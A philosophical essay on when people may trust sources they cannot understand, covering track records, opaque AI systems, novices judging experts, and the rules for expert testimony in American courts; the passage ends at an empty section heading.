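A perfect score does not prove that she never makes this mistake. If a fraction *p* of the mushrooms she calls edible are poisonous, the chance that 300 of them in a row are safe is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 0.5 per cent, that chance is about 22 per cent, so a perfect score would not be surprising. For 1 per cent it is about 5 per cent, and for 2 per cent it is about 0.2 per cent. By the 5 per cent threshold that statisticians usually use, the test rules out error rates above about 1 per cent. For any number *n* of verdicts without a mistake, the same calculation gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*,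 because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The bound is about 10 per cent after 30 correct verdicts and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

One per cent is the highest error rate that comfortably fits the test, and her true rate may well be zero. But if each mushroom independently had a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous and the visitor ate ten, the chance that at least one was poisonous would be nearly one in ten. He should find it more reassuring that the neighbours have eaten from her basket for thirty years. If they have eaten 30,000 of her mushrooms and nobody has fallen ill, the upper bound falls to one in 10,000, though nobody kept a record as carefully as the laboratory did.

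The bound also holds only for mushrooms drawn in the same way as those in the test. The other basket held 98 poisonous mushrooms, and she had caught all of them, so by the same rule she might miss up to about 3 per cent of poisonous ones. In her wood, where about a quarter of the mushrooms are poisonous, that miss rate would make about 1 per cent of the edible basket poisonous. In a wood where half are poisonous, it would make nearly 3 per cent of the edible basket poisonous, so her word would be less reliable there even though she would be just as good at telling mushrooms apart.

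### Medicine before mechanisms

Medicine provides the best-known examples of results that came before a correct explanation. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the doctors' clinic, compared their death rates. In the doctors' clinic, 459 of 4,010 women died in 1846 (11.4 per cent), compared with 105 of 3,754 in the midwives' clinic (2.8 per cent).

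The next spring a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, cut his finger during an autopsy and died of an illness that closely resembled childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room to the women, and in May 1847 he made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths in the clinic fell from 18.3 per cent in April to 2.2 per cent in June. In 1848, 45 of 3,556 women died, or 1.3 per cent, slightly lower than the rate in the midwives' clinic.

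Semmelweis was right that hands carried the disease, but he blamed decaying organic matter, whereas we now blame bacteria. He also insisted that such matter explained every case, even when he had to suppose that the woman's own body had produced it. A doctor who refused to wash until he heard a sound explanation would have found real faults in this one, and his patients would have kept dying. The death figures were a better guide than the theory. However, a record can show that a treatment works only after somebody has thought of trying it, and Semmelweis thought of chlorine because he had a theory. He would not have got the idea from the figures alone.

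Doctors have also prescribed drugs for decades without knowing how they worked. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out the main mechanism only in 1971. Psychiatrists have used lithium since 1949 and still disagree about why it steadies mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London uses both drugs to argue that medicine should not demand explanations from AI systems that it doesn't demand from its own treatments. He thinks that where doctors' knowledge of causes is patchy, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it.

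Treatments based on plausible mechanisms have also killed people. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a large trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

London's comparison works best when the AI system has been through something like that trial. A drug trial counts the patients who got better, but a diagnostic program's record often consists only of agreement with human labels. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that developers test the accuracy of such programs on cases with known labels. If the labels are wrong, a program can score well by repeating the mistakes. Aspirin also stays the same compound from year to year, whereas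 a software company may replace the model that produced the record.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft, has done most to adapt reliabilism to computers. He and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán later extended it to machine learning. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) describes it as an attempt to solve or avoid the problem of opacity, so that people can have good reason to trust results even when they cannot follow how they were produced. The existing models of trust, in instruments and in witnesses, do not quite fit. As *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out, a learning program turns complicated inputs into a simple reading, much as a thermometer does, but scientists understand how a thermometer works. It also makes claims, as a witness does, but nobody can hold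 it to account for them.

The 2018 version names four sources of evidence that a system is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which looks at whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts.

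Only the third is a track record in the ordinary sense. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán now sorts the indicators into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the "social construction of reliability". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the last as the practices that let people contest, audit and correct a system over time, such as stress tests and public and expert debate.

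The main rival to this approach is transparency, which justifies belief in an output by showing how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán and Jongsma object that transparency leads to a regress. Suppose a program sorts photographs of moles into cancerous and harmless, and a second program produces a heat map of the areas that mattered. The doctor now has to trust the heat map, but the second program may be as opaque as the first. This objection refutes the view that a heat map can replace a track record. Heat maps can still be useful, though, because a reliabilist can test the second program like any other. If covering the highlighted areas usually changes the diagnosis, the heat maps have a good record of their own.

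Durán doesn't think that high accuracy is enough, either. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán reads its score of 0.954 as being right about 95 per cent of the time, but the score is actually the chance that the network would rank a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently not just memorised the pictures. They then announced a law about the normality of non-criminal faces. Durán still considers the network unreliable, and compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they move.

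The comparison with Ptolemy helps the reliabilist more than Durán suggests. Someone who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month was right to use Ptolemy's tables, and went wrong only if he took them as evidence about why Mars moved. Similarly, the network may have had a good record of matching photographs to the pile they came from. But photographs of convicts and of other people can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with crime, so that record doesn't show that the network could tell whether a stranger is a criminal.

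Schmidt and Blatt observe that computational reliabilism has also moved away from Goldman's original theory, because it expects people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. They argue that most users cannot do this alone. A police officer who sends a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory cannot assess code by hundreds of unknown developers, so she needs institutions to certify it. The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. So although the robot doesn't have to explain any particular reading, somebody has to know roughly how it works to guess where it will fail.

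### Which process has the record?

The standard objection to reliabilism is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in a 1998 paper. The forager's belief about this mushroom came from a single event, but only types of event have success rates, and every event belongs to many types. She might be right 90 per cent of the time when she judges things by eye, which includes guessing distances, and 99.5 per cent of the time when she judges mushrooms from her own wood. Nobody has figures for how often she is right about those mushrooms in the rain at the age of 71. Her judgement of this mushroom belongs to all three types. If we make the type so narrow that it has one member, its success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, so every true belief counts as justified.

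Some reliabilists reply that the relevant type is whatever procedure her brain actually uses, which psychology can identify. Others say that it depends on the purposes of the person asking. A novice can usually rely on the narrowest type that has plenty of past cases and does not mix cases that differ in ways that matter, but someone must know which differences matter. Rain may change the colour of a mushroom's cap, for example, but the day of the week does not, and people learn this by studying mushrooms rather than by counting the forager's successes. Interpreting a record therefore always requires some causal knowledge, though that knowledge can come from someone other than the source.

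Computers make part of the problem easier, because engineers can freeze a version of a program and run it again on any set of cases, which nobody can do with the forager. But Schmidt and Blatt point out that the beliefs people form must be reliable, and this also depends on who is reading the screen. When the robot's display shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may be certain there is a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The robot's map of radiation currently works only for solid sources, so an officer in a room with contaminated air could read it exactly as displayed and draw a dangerous conclusion. On their account, a record earned with trained operators does not carry over to untrained ones.

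### When conditions change

A good record can also mislead people when circumstances change. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This method presumably worked well when there was little oil around. But oil polarises light even more strongly than water does, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Engineers have made the same mistake. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight, in 1996. Its guidance software included modules that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allotted for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

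The best-known medical case is harder for the reliabilist. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe several programs trained in the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another program, which produced readable rules, had a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have removed the treatment that made it true. The researchers decided that the neural network was too risky to use, since it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could inspect it to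 see what else it had learned. When Caruana's team later fitted a more readable model to the data, it also rated patients with heart disease or chest pain as low-risk.

A reliabilist can reply that the programs had a record only of predicting which patients die under usual care, while the hospital needed to know which would die if it sent them home. A proper trial of the programs at that second task would reveal the mistake. Smart and colleagues similarly advise users to keep checking that a model still fits the people it is meant to serve.

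This is correct but incomplete, because the trial would have found the mistake by letting patients with asthma come to harm. The doctors found it by reading one line and knowing something about asthma. They could measure how accurate the programs had been without an explanation, but an explanation was very useful for predicting where the programs would stop being accurate.

### Rare disasters and missing records

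Paul Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of an opaque process, raised a different objection: a single mistake can be bad enough that we should stop trusting a source, even if the source is right so often that the mistake hardly changes its average. Durán gives the example of a facial recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects, but one day places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Humphreys thought such an error could undermine belief in the source's expertise.

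Durán replies that these errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Broadly, the right response is to decide in advance when to suspend or revise an assessment of the program, instead of waiting for a disaster. The Ariane failure fits this account well, since a formal check of the old module would have caught the problem. The account is less useful when nobody can tell which indicator is missing until something goes wrong.

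A simpler reply is to stop averaging mistakes that do different amounts of harm. The forager's two errors wasted two good mushrooms, but calling a single poisonous mushroom safe could have killed someone. The visitor should therefore ask how often she makes that kind of error, and want a lower rate than he would accept for wasted mushrooms. Schmidt and Blatt argue more generally that the higher the moral stakes, the more often a process has to be right before it counts as reliable.

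However, it takes a very large record to show that an error rate is low. Suppose one mushroom in every thousand in the wood belongs to a deadly species that the forager cannot tell from an edible one. A random sample of 400 mushrooms has about a 67 per cent chance of containing none of that species, so the laboratory would probably have missed the problem.

Some claims can never be checked, or can be checked only too late to give their source a useful record. An engineer who says that a store of nuclear waste will stay sealed for 10,000 years will not live to find out whether she was right. The reliabilist can rely instead on a record of similar claims that can be checked sooner. The methods that astronomers use to predict the eclipse of 2130 also predict next year's eclipses, which anyone can check. The engineer can point to shorter tests of the same rock and steel. The longer the gap between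 the tests and the claim, the more she has to argue that nothing important will change in between, and that argument is an explanation. If a source makes a one-off claim that resembles nothing it has been right about before, a consistent reliabilist should say that its record gives us no reason to believe the claim.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even when a source has an excellent record, the hearer still has to decide what to do with his own opinion. Lackey and Zagzebski's dispute over human authorities has spread to AI systems. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls systems that are reliably better than their users in some field artificial epistemic authorities. He rejects the view that such a system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons.

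The case for replacement is Raz's argument again, and it looks stronger for machines, since a program that reads scans doesn't get tired. Lange replies that the usual objections to total deference are also stronger. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken account of everything they know. A system can also shape what its users see, which makes it harder for them to notice that it has misled them. And a doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained verdict has no reasons left. Lange adds that these systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. That is true of most programs that read scans, but today's chatbots often express doubt and write out reasoning, though neither is necessarily reliable.

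He proposes that users should defer to a proven system by default, and hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* similarly argues that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use an output in further deliberation. The asthma case shows why the fourth exception is worth having, because the doctors knew something about intensive care that was not in the model.

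In practice, Lange's position is closer to replacement than it sounds. When none of the exceptions applies, the user defers. The dispute is about how often people should invoke the exceptions, and a record can help to settle that too. Suppose a program misreads 50 of every 1,000 scans, and a radiologist overrules it on 40 of the 1,000. If she is right about 25 of the 40, she corrects 25 mistakes and introduces 15, so the number of misread scans falls to 40. If she is right about only 10, it rises to 70. She helps whenever she is right about more than half of the cases she overrules. A hospital can count these cases, and if she is right about fewer than half, she should overrule the program less.

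Lange thinks few current systems easily meet his standard for an epistemic authority, which includes sustained accuracy and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow programs for medical imaging come closest, if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation. He also hopes that weighing the system's results will keep doctors in practice. It may, but a doctor who agrees with a program 99 times out of 100 gets little practice at disagreeing with it.

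### Decisions that people are entitled to contest

Smart and colleagues accept most of the reliabilist case. They think calls for explainable AI are probably misplaced if the aim is only to justify believing an output. Their objection concerns how people act on the output. Some American courts have used an algorithm called COMPAS to score how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and judges may consider the score when deciding whether to release someone. Smart and colleagues argue that such a decision needs a moral justification, which accuracy alone cannot provide. The prisoner must be able to contest the decision, and some person must be answerable for it. If the score is opaque, the prisoner cannot offer extenuating circumstances or new information. They also complain that a score based on 10,000 other prisoners cannot explain why this one is likely to be arrested again.

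The last complaint applies too widely. The forager's record is also about other mushrooms, and people rely on the same sort of evidence whenever they take a medicine that worked for most of the patients in a trial. The prisoner's case is different because a prisoner has a claim to be heard.

A reliabilist can grant all of this, because it concerns what we owe to people rather than whether a claim is true. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* similarly distinguishes relying on a system's outputs from an "extra factor" in trust concerning moral motives. Smart and colleagues propose surrounding the machine with a "moral wrapper" of human procedures that allow challenge and accountability. Some of this is possible without inspecting the algorithm. If the court tells a prisoner which facts went into his score, he can show that it used a conviction that wasn't his. The judge can also give her own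 reasons for the sentence and answer for them on appeal.

Durán and Jongsma defend opaque algorithms in medicine, but they also think that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act. A program may correctly predict that an operation would give each of two patients another year of life. One may want the operation, and the other may prefer to spend the time she has at home.

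## The view that an explanation is fallible evidence of competence

Novices often have no track record by which to judge a source. No laboratory has tested the accuracy of the lecturer who calls the mushroom poisonous, and the visitor has to decide by lunchtime. But he can still ask the lecturer and the forager to explain their claims. On the third view, their explanations are evidence of their competence, like a diploma or a friend's recommendation. This evidence can mislead him because some experts explain badly and some frauds explain well.

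People who hold this view can define an expert without requiring the ability to explain. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is competent by an absolute standard. He thinks such a person need not understand why her answers are true, and gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who reached correct solutions to many difficult problems without proving them. If expertise is defined this way, an explanation can only be a sign that someone is an expert, and the question is how good a sign it is.

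### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- agreement from other experts;
- the opinions of people who assess experts, including the degrees and licences they award;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' past results.

Agreement can be worth less than it looks. Suppose ten neighbours also tell the visitor that the mushroom is edible. If they are all repeating what the forager told them, he still has only her opinion. Goldman makes the point with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the mushroom is edible, and suppose the forager believes H. Her grandson's agreement is further evidence for H only if

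P(he agrees | she believes H, and H is true) > P(he agrees | she believes H, and H is false).

The grandson can fail this condition even if he sometimes disagrees with her. If he agrees with her four times in five whether she is right or wrong, both probabilities are 0.8, and the visitor learns nothing new from his agreement. His agreement would help if he had examined the mushroom himself, or had heard her reasons and tried to find fault with them, because he might then have caught a mistake.

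The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. He therefore thinks a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group, and he would not advise anyone to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

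Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement too, because examiners pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider basic. A diploma is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. A diploma in astrology, for example, shows that its holder agrees with other astrologers.

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about her competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study. But someone who knows no oncology can still treat the gap as a reason to discount a favourable report that a company paid for. He is in a worse position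 when a whole field shares a bias, because the other experts he consults will share it too.

### Judging the argument and judging the arguer

An expert's arguments can help a novice in two ways. The first is what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, in which the hearer believes an argument's conclusion because he has gained good reason to believe its premises and to think they strongly support it. A visitor who knew enough botany could do this with the lecturer's remarks about gills and toxins, but the actual visitor mostly can't, because the premises are esoteric.

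Some of the lecturer's claims may be exoteric, though, meaning that the visitor can check them himself. If the lecturer says that the mushroom has a ring around its stem, and the visitor can see that it doesn't, he has reason to trust the lecturer less, even without knowing any botany. The same is true if the lecturer contradicts himself. A novice is therefore better at catching some bad arguments than at confirming good ones.

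In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer reasons from the way someone argues to how much she knows, and from there to how likely she is to be right. Suppose a visitor hears a mycologist argue with a lecturer. She rebuts every piece of evidence he offers, and he has no answer to hers. The visitor cannot tell whether her rebuttals are sound. Goldman thinks the visitor may still reasonably take her "dialectical superiority" as a sign that she has more information or better methods, because that may be the best explanation of how the argument went. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

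Both steps of this inference can fail. The mycologist may have won because she has had this argument many times before, and a person who knows more in general can still be wrong about one mushroom. The method is also unfair to sources like the forager, who would never rebut anything, so anyone who argued with her would win, however bad his own record was.

The philosopher Edward Craig had already described the general problem in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). Craig thought people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. An inquirer who doesn't know the answer can't directly recognise who has it right, so he looks for what Craig calls an indicator property, a detectable feature that tends to go with being right. If he is in a windowless office and wants to know whether it's raining, he might ask a colleague who has just come in with a wet umbrella.

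Grundmann thinks skill in argument fails as an indicator of expertise. A layperson can detect fast replies and frequent objections, but a quack can produce them as well as an expert. The layperson could look instead for good objections and correct answers, but only an expert can recognise them. Grundmann raises the same difficulty about using successful teaching as an indicator, since astrologers and phrenologists had successful pupils too.

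Examples like these show that the indicator is fallible, which Goldman accepts. It can still be useful if it is more common among experts than among other people, and that depends partly on how many people are trying to imitate it. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whose 1998 article on scientific testimony Goldman cites, warned that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market existed in the time of the sophists and exists now in courts where each side hires its own witnesses.

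### What a good explanation is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much imitation matters. Suppose that 30 per cent of self-described expert foragers are competent, and that 80 per cent of the competent ones and 20 per cent of the others can explain their verdicts well. A visitor who knows nothing else about one of these foragers asks her to explain a verdict.

Out of every 100 self-declared foragers, 30 are competent, and 24 of those explain well. Of the other 70, 14 explain well. So 24 of the 38 who explain well are competent, and a good explanation should raise the visitor's confidence that a forager is competent from 30 to about 63 per cent. Only 6 of the 62 who explain badly are competent, so a bad explanation should lower that confidence to about 10 per cent.

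Bayes' theorem gives the same result in odds form. The odds that the person is competent start at 30 to 70. A good explanation multiplies them by 80/20, or 4, and a bad one multiplies them by 20/80, or a quarter. A visitor who started with different odds would use the same multipliers.

If a school taught people to talk like foragers, and 75 per cent of the incompetent ones learned to explain well, a good explanation would multiply the odds of competence by only 80/75. That would raise the visitor's confidence from 30 per cent to about 31, and a bad explanation would lower it to about 26. The table also includes a case in which nobody coaches the incompetent foragers, but most of the competent ones explain badly.

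| | Competent people who explain well | Others who explain well | Chance of competence after a good explanation | Chance of competence after a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Coached frauds | 80% | 75% | 31% | 26% |
| Tongue-tied experts | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |

A bad explanation is weak evidence of incompetence in both altered cases. Few incompetent people still explain badly after the coaching, and when the experts are inarticulate, bad explanations also come from many competent people.

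The visitor also has to consider what else he knows. Suppose the laboratory's results make him 98 per cent sure that the forager is competent. If the original rates of 80 and 20 per cent also hold among people with results like hers, her failure to explain should lower his confidence only to about 92 per cent. The same failure by a stranger would have left him 10 per cent sure that the stranger was competent.

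The coached case shows that how useful the test is depends on how much harder it is for incompetent people to pass than for competent ones. If a visitor insisted on explanations in Latin, the test would be very hard to fake, but he would learn only who knew Latin. Follow-up questions are more useful, because a fraud can memorise a speech about gills much more easily than he can prepare for every question about them.

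Economists and biologists have developed this idea as costly signalling theory, and *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies it to generative AI. Writing articulate prose used to take much education and editing, so polish was an imperfect signal of competence. Language models have reduced that effort to almost nothing, whatever the author knows about the subject. They can also answer follow-up questions, so a fraud with a phone no longer needs schooling to do so.

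Borrowed answers aren't always a problem for the listener. Grundmann imagines a man, Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers anything Max asks. Max is not an expert, but somebody who believed what he passed on would nearly always be right. Likewise, a lecturer who reads his answers off a phone is as reliable as the system that writes them, provided he repeats them correctly, so the visitor needs to know how competent the system is.

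### Whether novices should judge experts at all

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that philosophers should stop looking for tests of this kind. He accepts that Goldman's five criteria are appropriate for telling reliable experts from unreliable ones, and that people use them. But he argues that they can't help a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust, because applying them properly takes expertise.

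He goes through the list using the debate about climate change. Both sides can find people who argue smoothly, and he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Climate contrarians admit that most scientists disagree with them, but blame groupthink. To answer that charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another, because all scientists do so to some extent and the right amount differs by field. The contrarians also accuse climate scientists of having financial motives, and they can find allies with excellent credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, who was president of the National Academy of Sciences.

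Levy thinks past results are less helpful than they seem, even for car repairs. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. He adds that disputes tend not to last where a record is easy to interpret, because "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

Levy then compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", philosophers' term for an expert who relies on her own assessment of the evidence to settle questions in someone else's field. An expert on how viruses evolve usually isn't competent to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm, and other people should discount her opinion if she tries. According to Levy, a novice who judges a dispute between experts is at least as unreliable, so people who learn that they formed a belief this way have a reason to doubt it.

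On his account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university also trusts the people it gives degrees to. A climate sceptic reasons the same way, but the institutions he trusts happen to be unreliable, so checking credentials more carefully wouldn't help him.

Levy discusses a more hopeful view from Elizabeth Anderson (2011). She thinks ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones, often with a simple web search. They can give more weight to someone with a doctorate than to someone with a first degree, and still more to an active researcher. She thinks the main problem is that people are not disposed to use these criteria, so she wants to encourage dialogue across party lines. Her diagnosis may be true of many people, but it doesn't help a citizen who searches and finds professors on both sides.

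A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that novices could look at patterns of training and citation, since genuine experts usually belong to a long line of teachers and students who cite one another. Levy agrees that this would expose cranks but doubts it would expose sophisticated mimics, who can claim that they are the true heirs of the tradition and that gatekeepers keep them out of the journals.

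Grundmann also thinks that laypeople shouldn't judge experts' arguments. He suggests they can instead treat membership of the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise, because science at its best selects trained people, rewards rigour and makes them compete. They can then believe what most of its members agree on, unless they learn that the selection has gone wrong, as it did in the Soviet Union under Lysenko. This is good advice for many questions, but a novice who already suspects that scientists are corrupt will not accept its starting point, as Levy points out. It also doesn't help the visitor judge the forager, who is not a scientist.

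Levy's argument is convincing about the disputes he has in mind, which have lasted because well-funded people worked hard to look like experts. Those disputes resemble the coached case in the table, where an explanation is almost no evidence of competence. The argument is less convincing as a reason to give up on the problem in general. Foraging has no comparable funded effort to imitate experts, and Levy allows that a better repair record is a useful guide when choosing between two mechanics.

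The comparison with trespassing is also imperfect. A trespasser is less reliable than the experts she contradicts, so she would do better to believe them. But a patient whose two surgeons disagree has no agreed expert opinion to follow. If he has to choose between them, even a weak indicator of competence is better than tossing a coin, as long as it doesn't make him very confident.

Levy prefers changing the novice's surroundings to training the novice. He wants mechanisms that give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts more prominent than charlatans, and he compares them to the trade associations that formed when buyers no longer knew sellers personally. In effect, these mechanisms would make competence harder to fake. He admits that they are hard to set up without giving too much power to whoever runs them.

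### Signs of competence in AI systems

Language models are an extreme version of the coached case, since they can explain almost anything fluently. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that people have long taken a good explanation of why a solution works as a sign that the speaker understands the causes involved. Models now produce coherent, confident explanations full of the right terminology, perhaps without the competence that such explanations suggest in a person. Two groups of researchers proposed other signs of competence in 2026.

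In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to have three properties, starting with demonstrable competence. Before a system goes into wide use, experts would test it on difficult tasks in each field, against thresholds agreed beforehand. They would also test whether it can tell established facts from speculation and whether it keeps its knowledge up to date. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also revise what it says about the Church's views.

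The second property is falsifiability. A system should be able to provide an audit trail showing the evidence for a conclusion, the tools it used, and how it vetted its sources and weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Marchal and colleagues insist that the trail must be faithful. The third property is a set of intellectual virtues, such as truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge and readiness to revise a view.

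These signs differ in how easy they are to fake. A system is unlikely to pass a difficult test by accident if its developers haven't seen the questions. An audit trail is useful to the extent that somebody can check what it contains. If the lecturer says that a pink spore print on paper would change his mind, he has given the visitor something to look for. But a system can easily learn to say that it might be wrong, and this is evidence of humility only if it says so more often when it *is* wrong.

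Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They draw on Craig's account of the good informant and set three conditions:

- the system must communicate its limits in a way that the user can act on, and go on doing so when the user presses it;
- the user must be able to inspect, question and contest the output;
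- the system must not downgrade what some users know or need because of who they are.

*Mata v. Avianca* illustrates the first condition. Two American lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the cases, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. The court sanctioned both lawyers. As Karnatak and colleagues point out, ChatGPT failed twice, and more caution in its first answer would not have prevented the second failure. The lawyer had relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own claims, which it could do as easily for invented cases as for real ones.

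The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In tests that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025, three commercial legal research tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but she has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the claim. A citation is therefore good evidence only when somebody has the time and skill to check it.

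Questions with no right answer can test a system's humility without relying on its own words. Karnatak and colleagues cite a medical benchmark, MetaMedQA, that includes multiple-choice questions whose correct option is missing. Models that scored highly on ordinary medical questions did not necessarily notice the omission. They also describe AVA-AI, a system that answers questions from a fixed library of reports. When the library held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer 40 to 70 per cent of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't capable of much. Once the library had grown to over 4,000 reports, the system declined less than 10 per cent of the time, and users began to read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. The early users may have been right, since a system with 50 reports can't answer much. The lower refusal rate doesn't show that the system declined the right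 questions.

The third condition mostly concerns fairness, but it also affects what a novice can learn by asking. In the IatroBench benchmark, researchers gave five models the same 22 medical cases, presented as coming from either a patient or a physician, and the models gave the physician fuller guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug's dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. A patient who judged the system's knowledge by that answer would have underestimated it.

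Karnatak and colleagues treat all three conditions as necessary, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Someone who treats explanations as evidence should disagree, because a long enough track record on similar questions can make up for being unable to inspect an answer. The conditions work better as a list of what to look for when there is no such record.

### Expert witnesses in American courts

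American judges have to decide which experts a jury may hear. They usually know little about the field, and the witnesses come from the kind of market Brewer warned about. From 1923, the leading test in federal courts was whether the scientific principle behind the testimony had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court replaced this test with a more flexible inquiry. Judges may consider whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential rate of error, and whether the field accepts it. Goldman notes that none of these criteria is necessary or sufficient.

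Peer review and general acceptance are evidence from other experts, and an error rate is a track record. The Court did not include how well the witness explains herself. Judges still require reasons, as *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision. It said that a court need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert" (the expert's say-so).

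*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to witnesses who rely on skill or experience rather than science. After a tyre blew out on a minivan, killing a passenger, the family's expert said that the tyre was defective. He explained that he looked for four physical signs that the owner had misused a tyre, and if he found fewer than two, he generally concluded that a defect was to blame. Although his explanation was clear, the Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him, partly because there was no sign that other experts used his test or that any published work supported it.

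In the same opinion, the Court mentioned a perfume tester "able to distinguish among 140 odors at a sniff". It said that a judge might usefully ask whether others in the field would accept the way he had prepared. It did not say that he must explain how he tells the odours apart, which he probably couldn't do. A court could also test him with unlabelled bottles.

The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence was stricter in its note to the 2000 version of Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. According to the note, the judge must do more than take the word of a witness who relies mainly on experience. The witness must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how she has reliably applied it to the facts.

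Suppose a dinner guest falls ill and sues, and his lawyer calls the forager to testify that the leftover mushrooms are poisonous. She can point to the laboratory's results to show that her experience is a sufficient basis for her opinion. She can also say that she examined the leftovers in good light, though nobody has tested her on cooked mushrooms. But she cannot explain how thirty years of experience led her to this conclusion. A judge who applied the note literally might exclude her testimony, while one who gave more weight to her error rate might allow it. The perfume tester example suggests that the second judge would be closer to what the Supreme Court had in mind.

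### Evidence from machines

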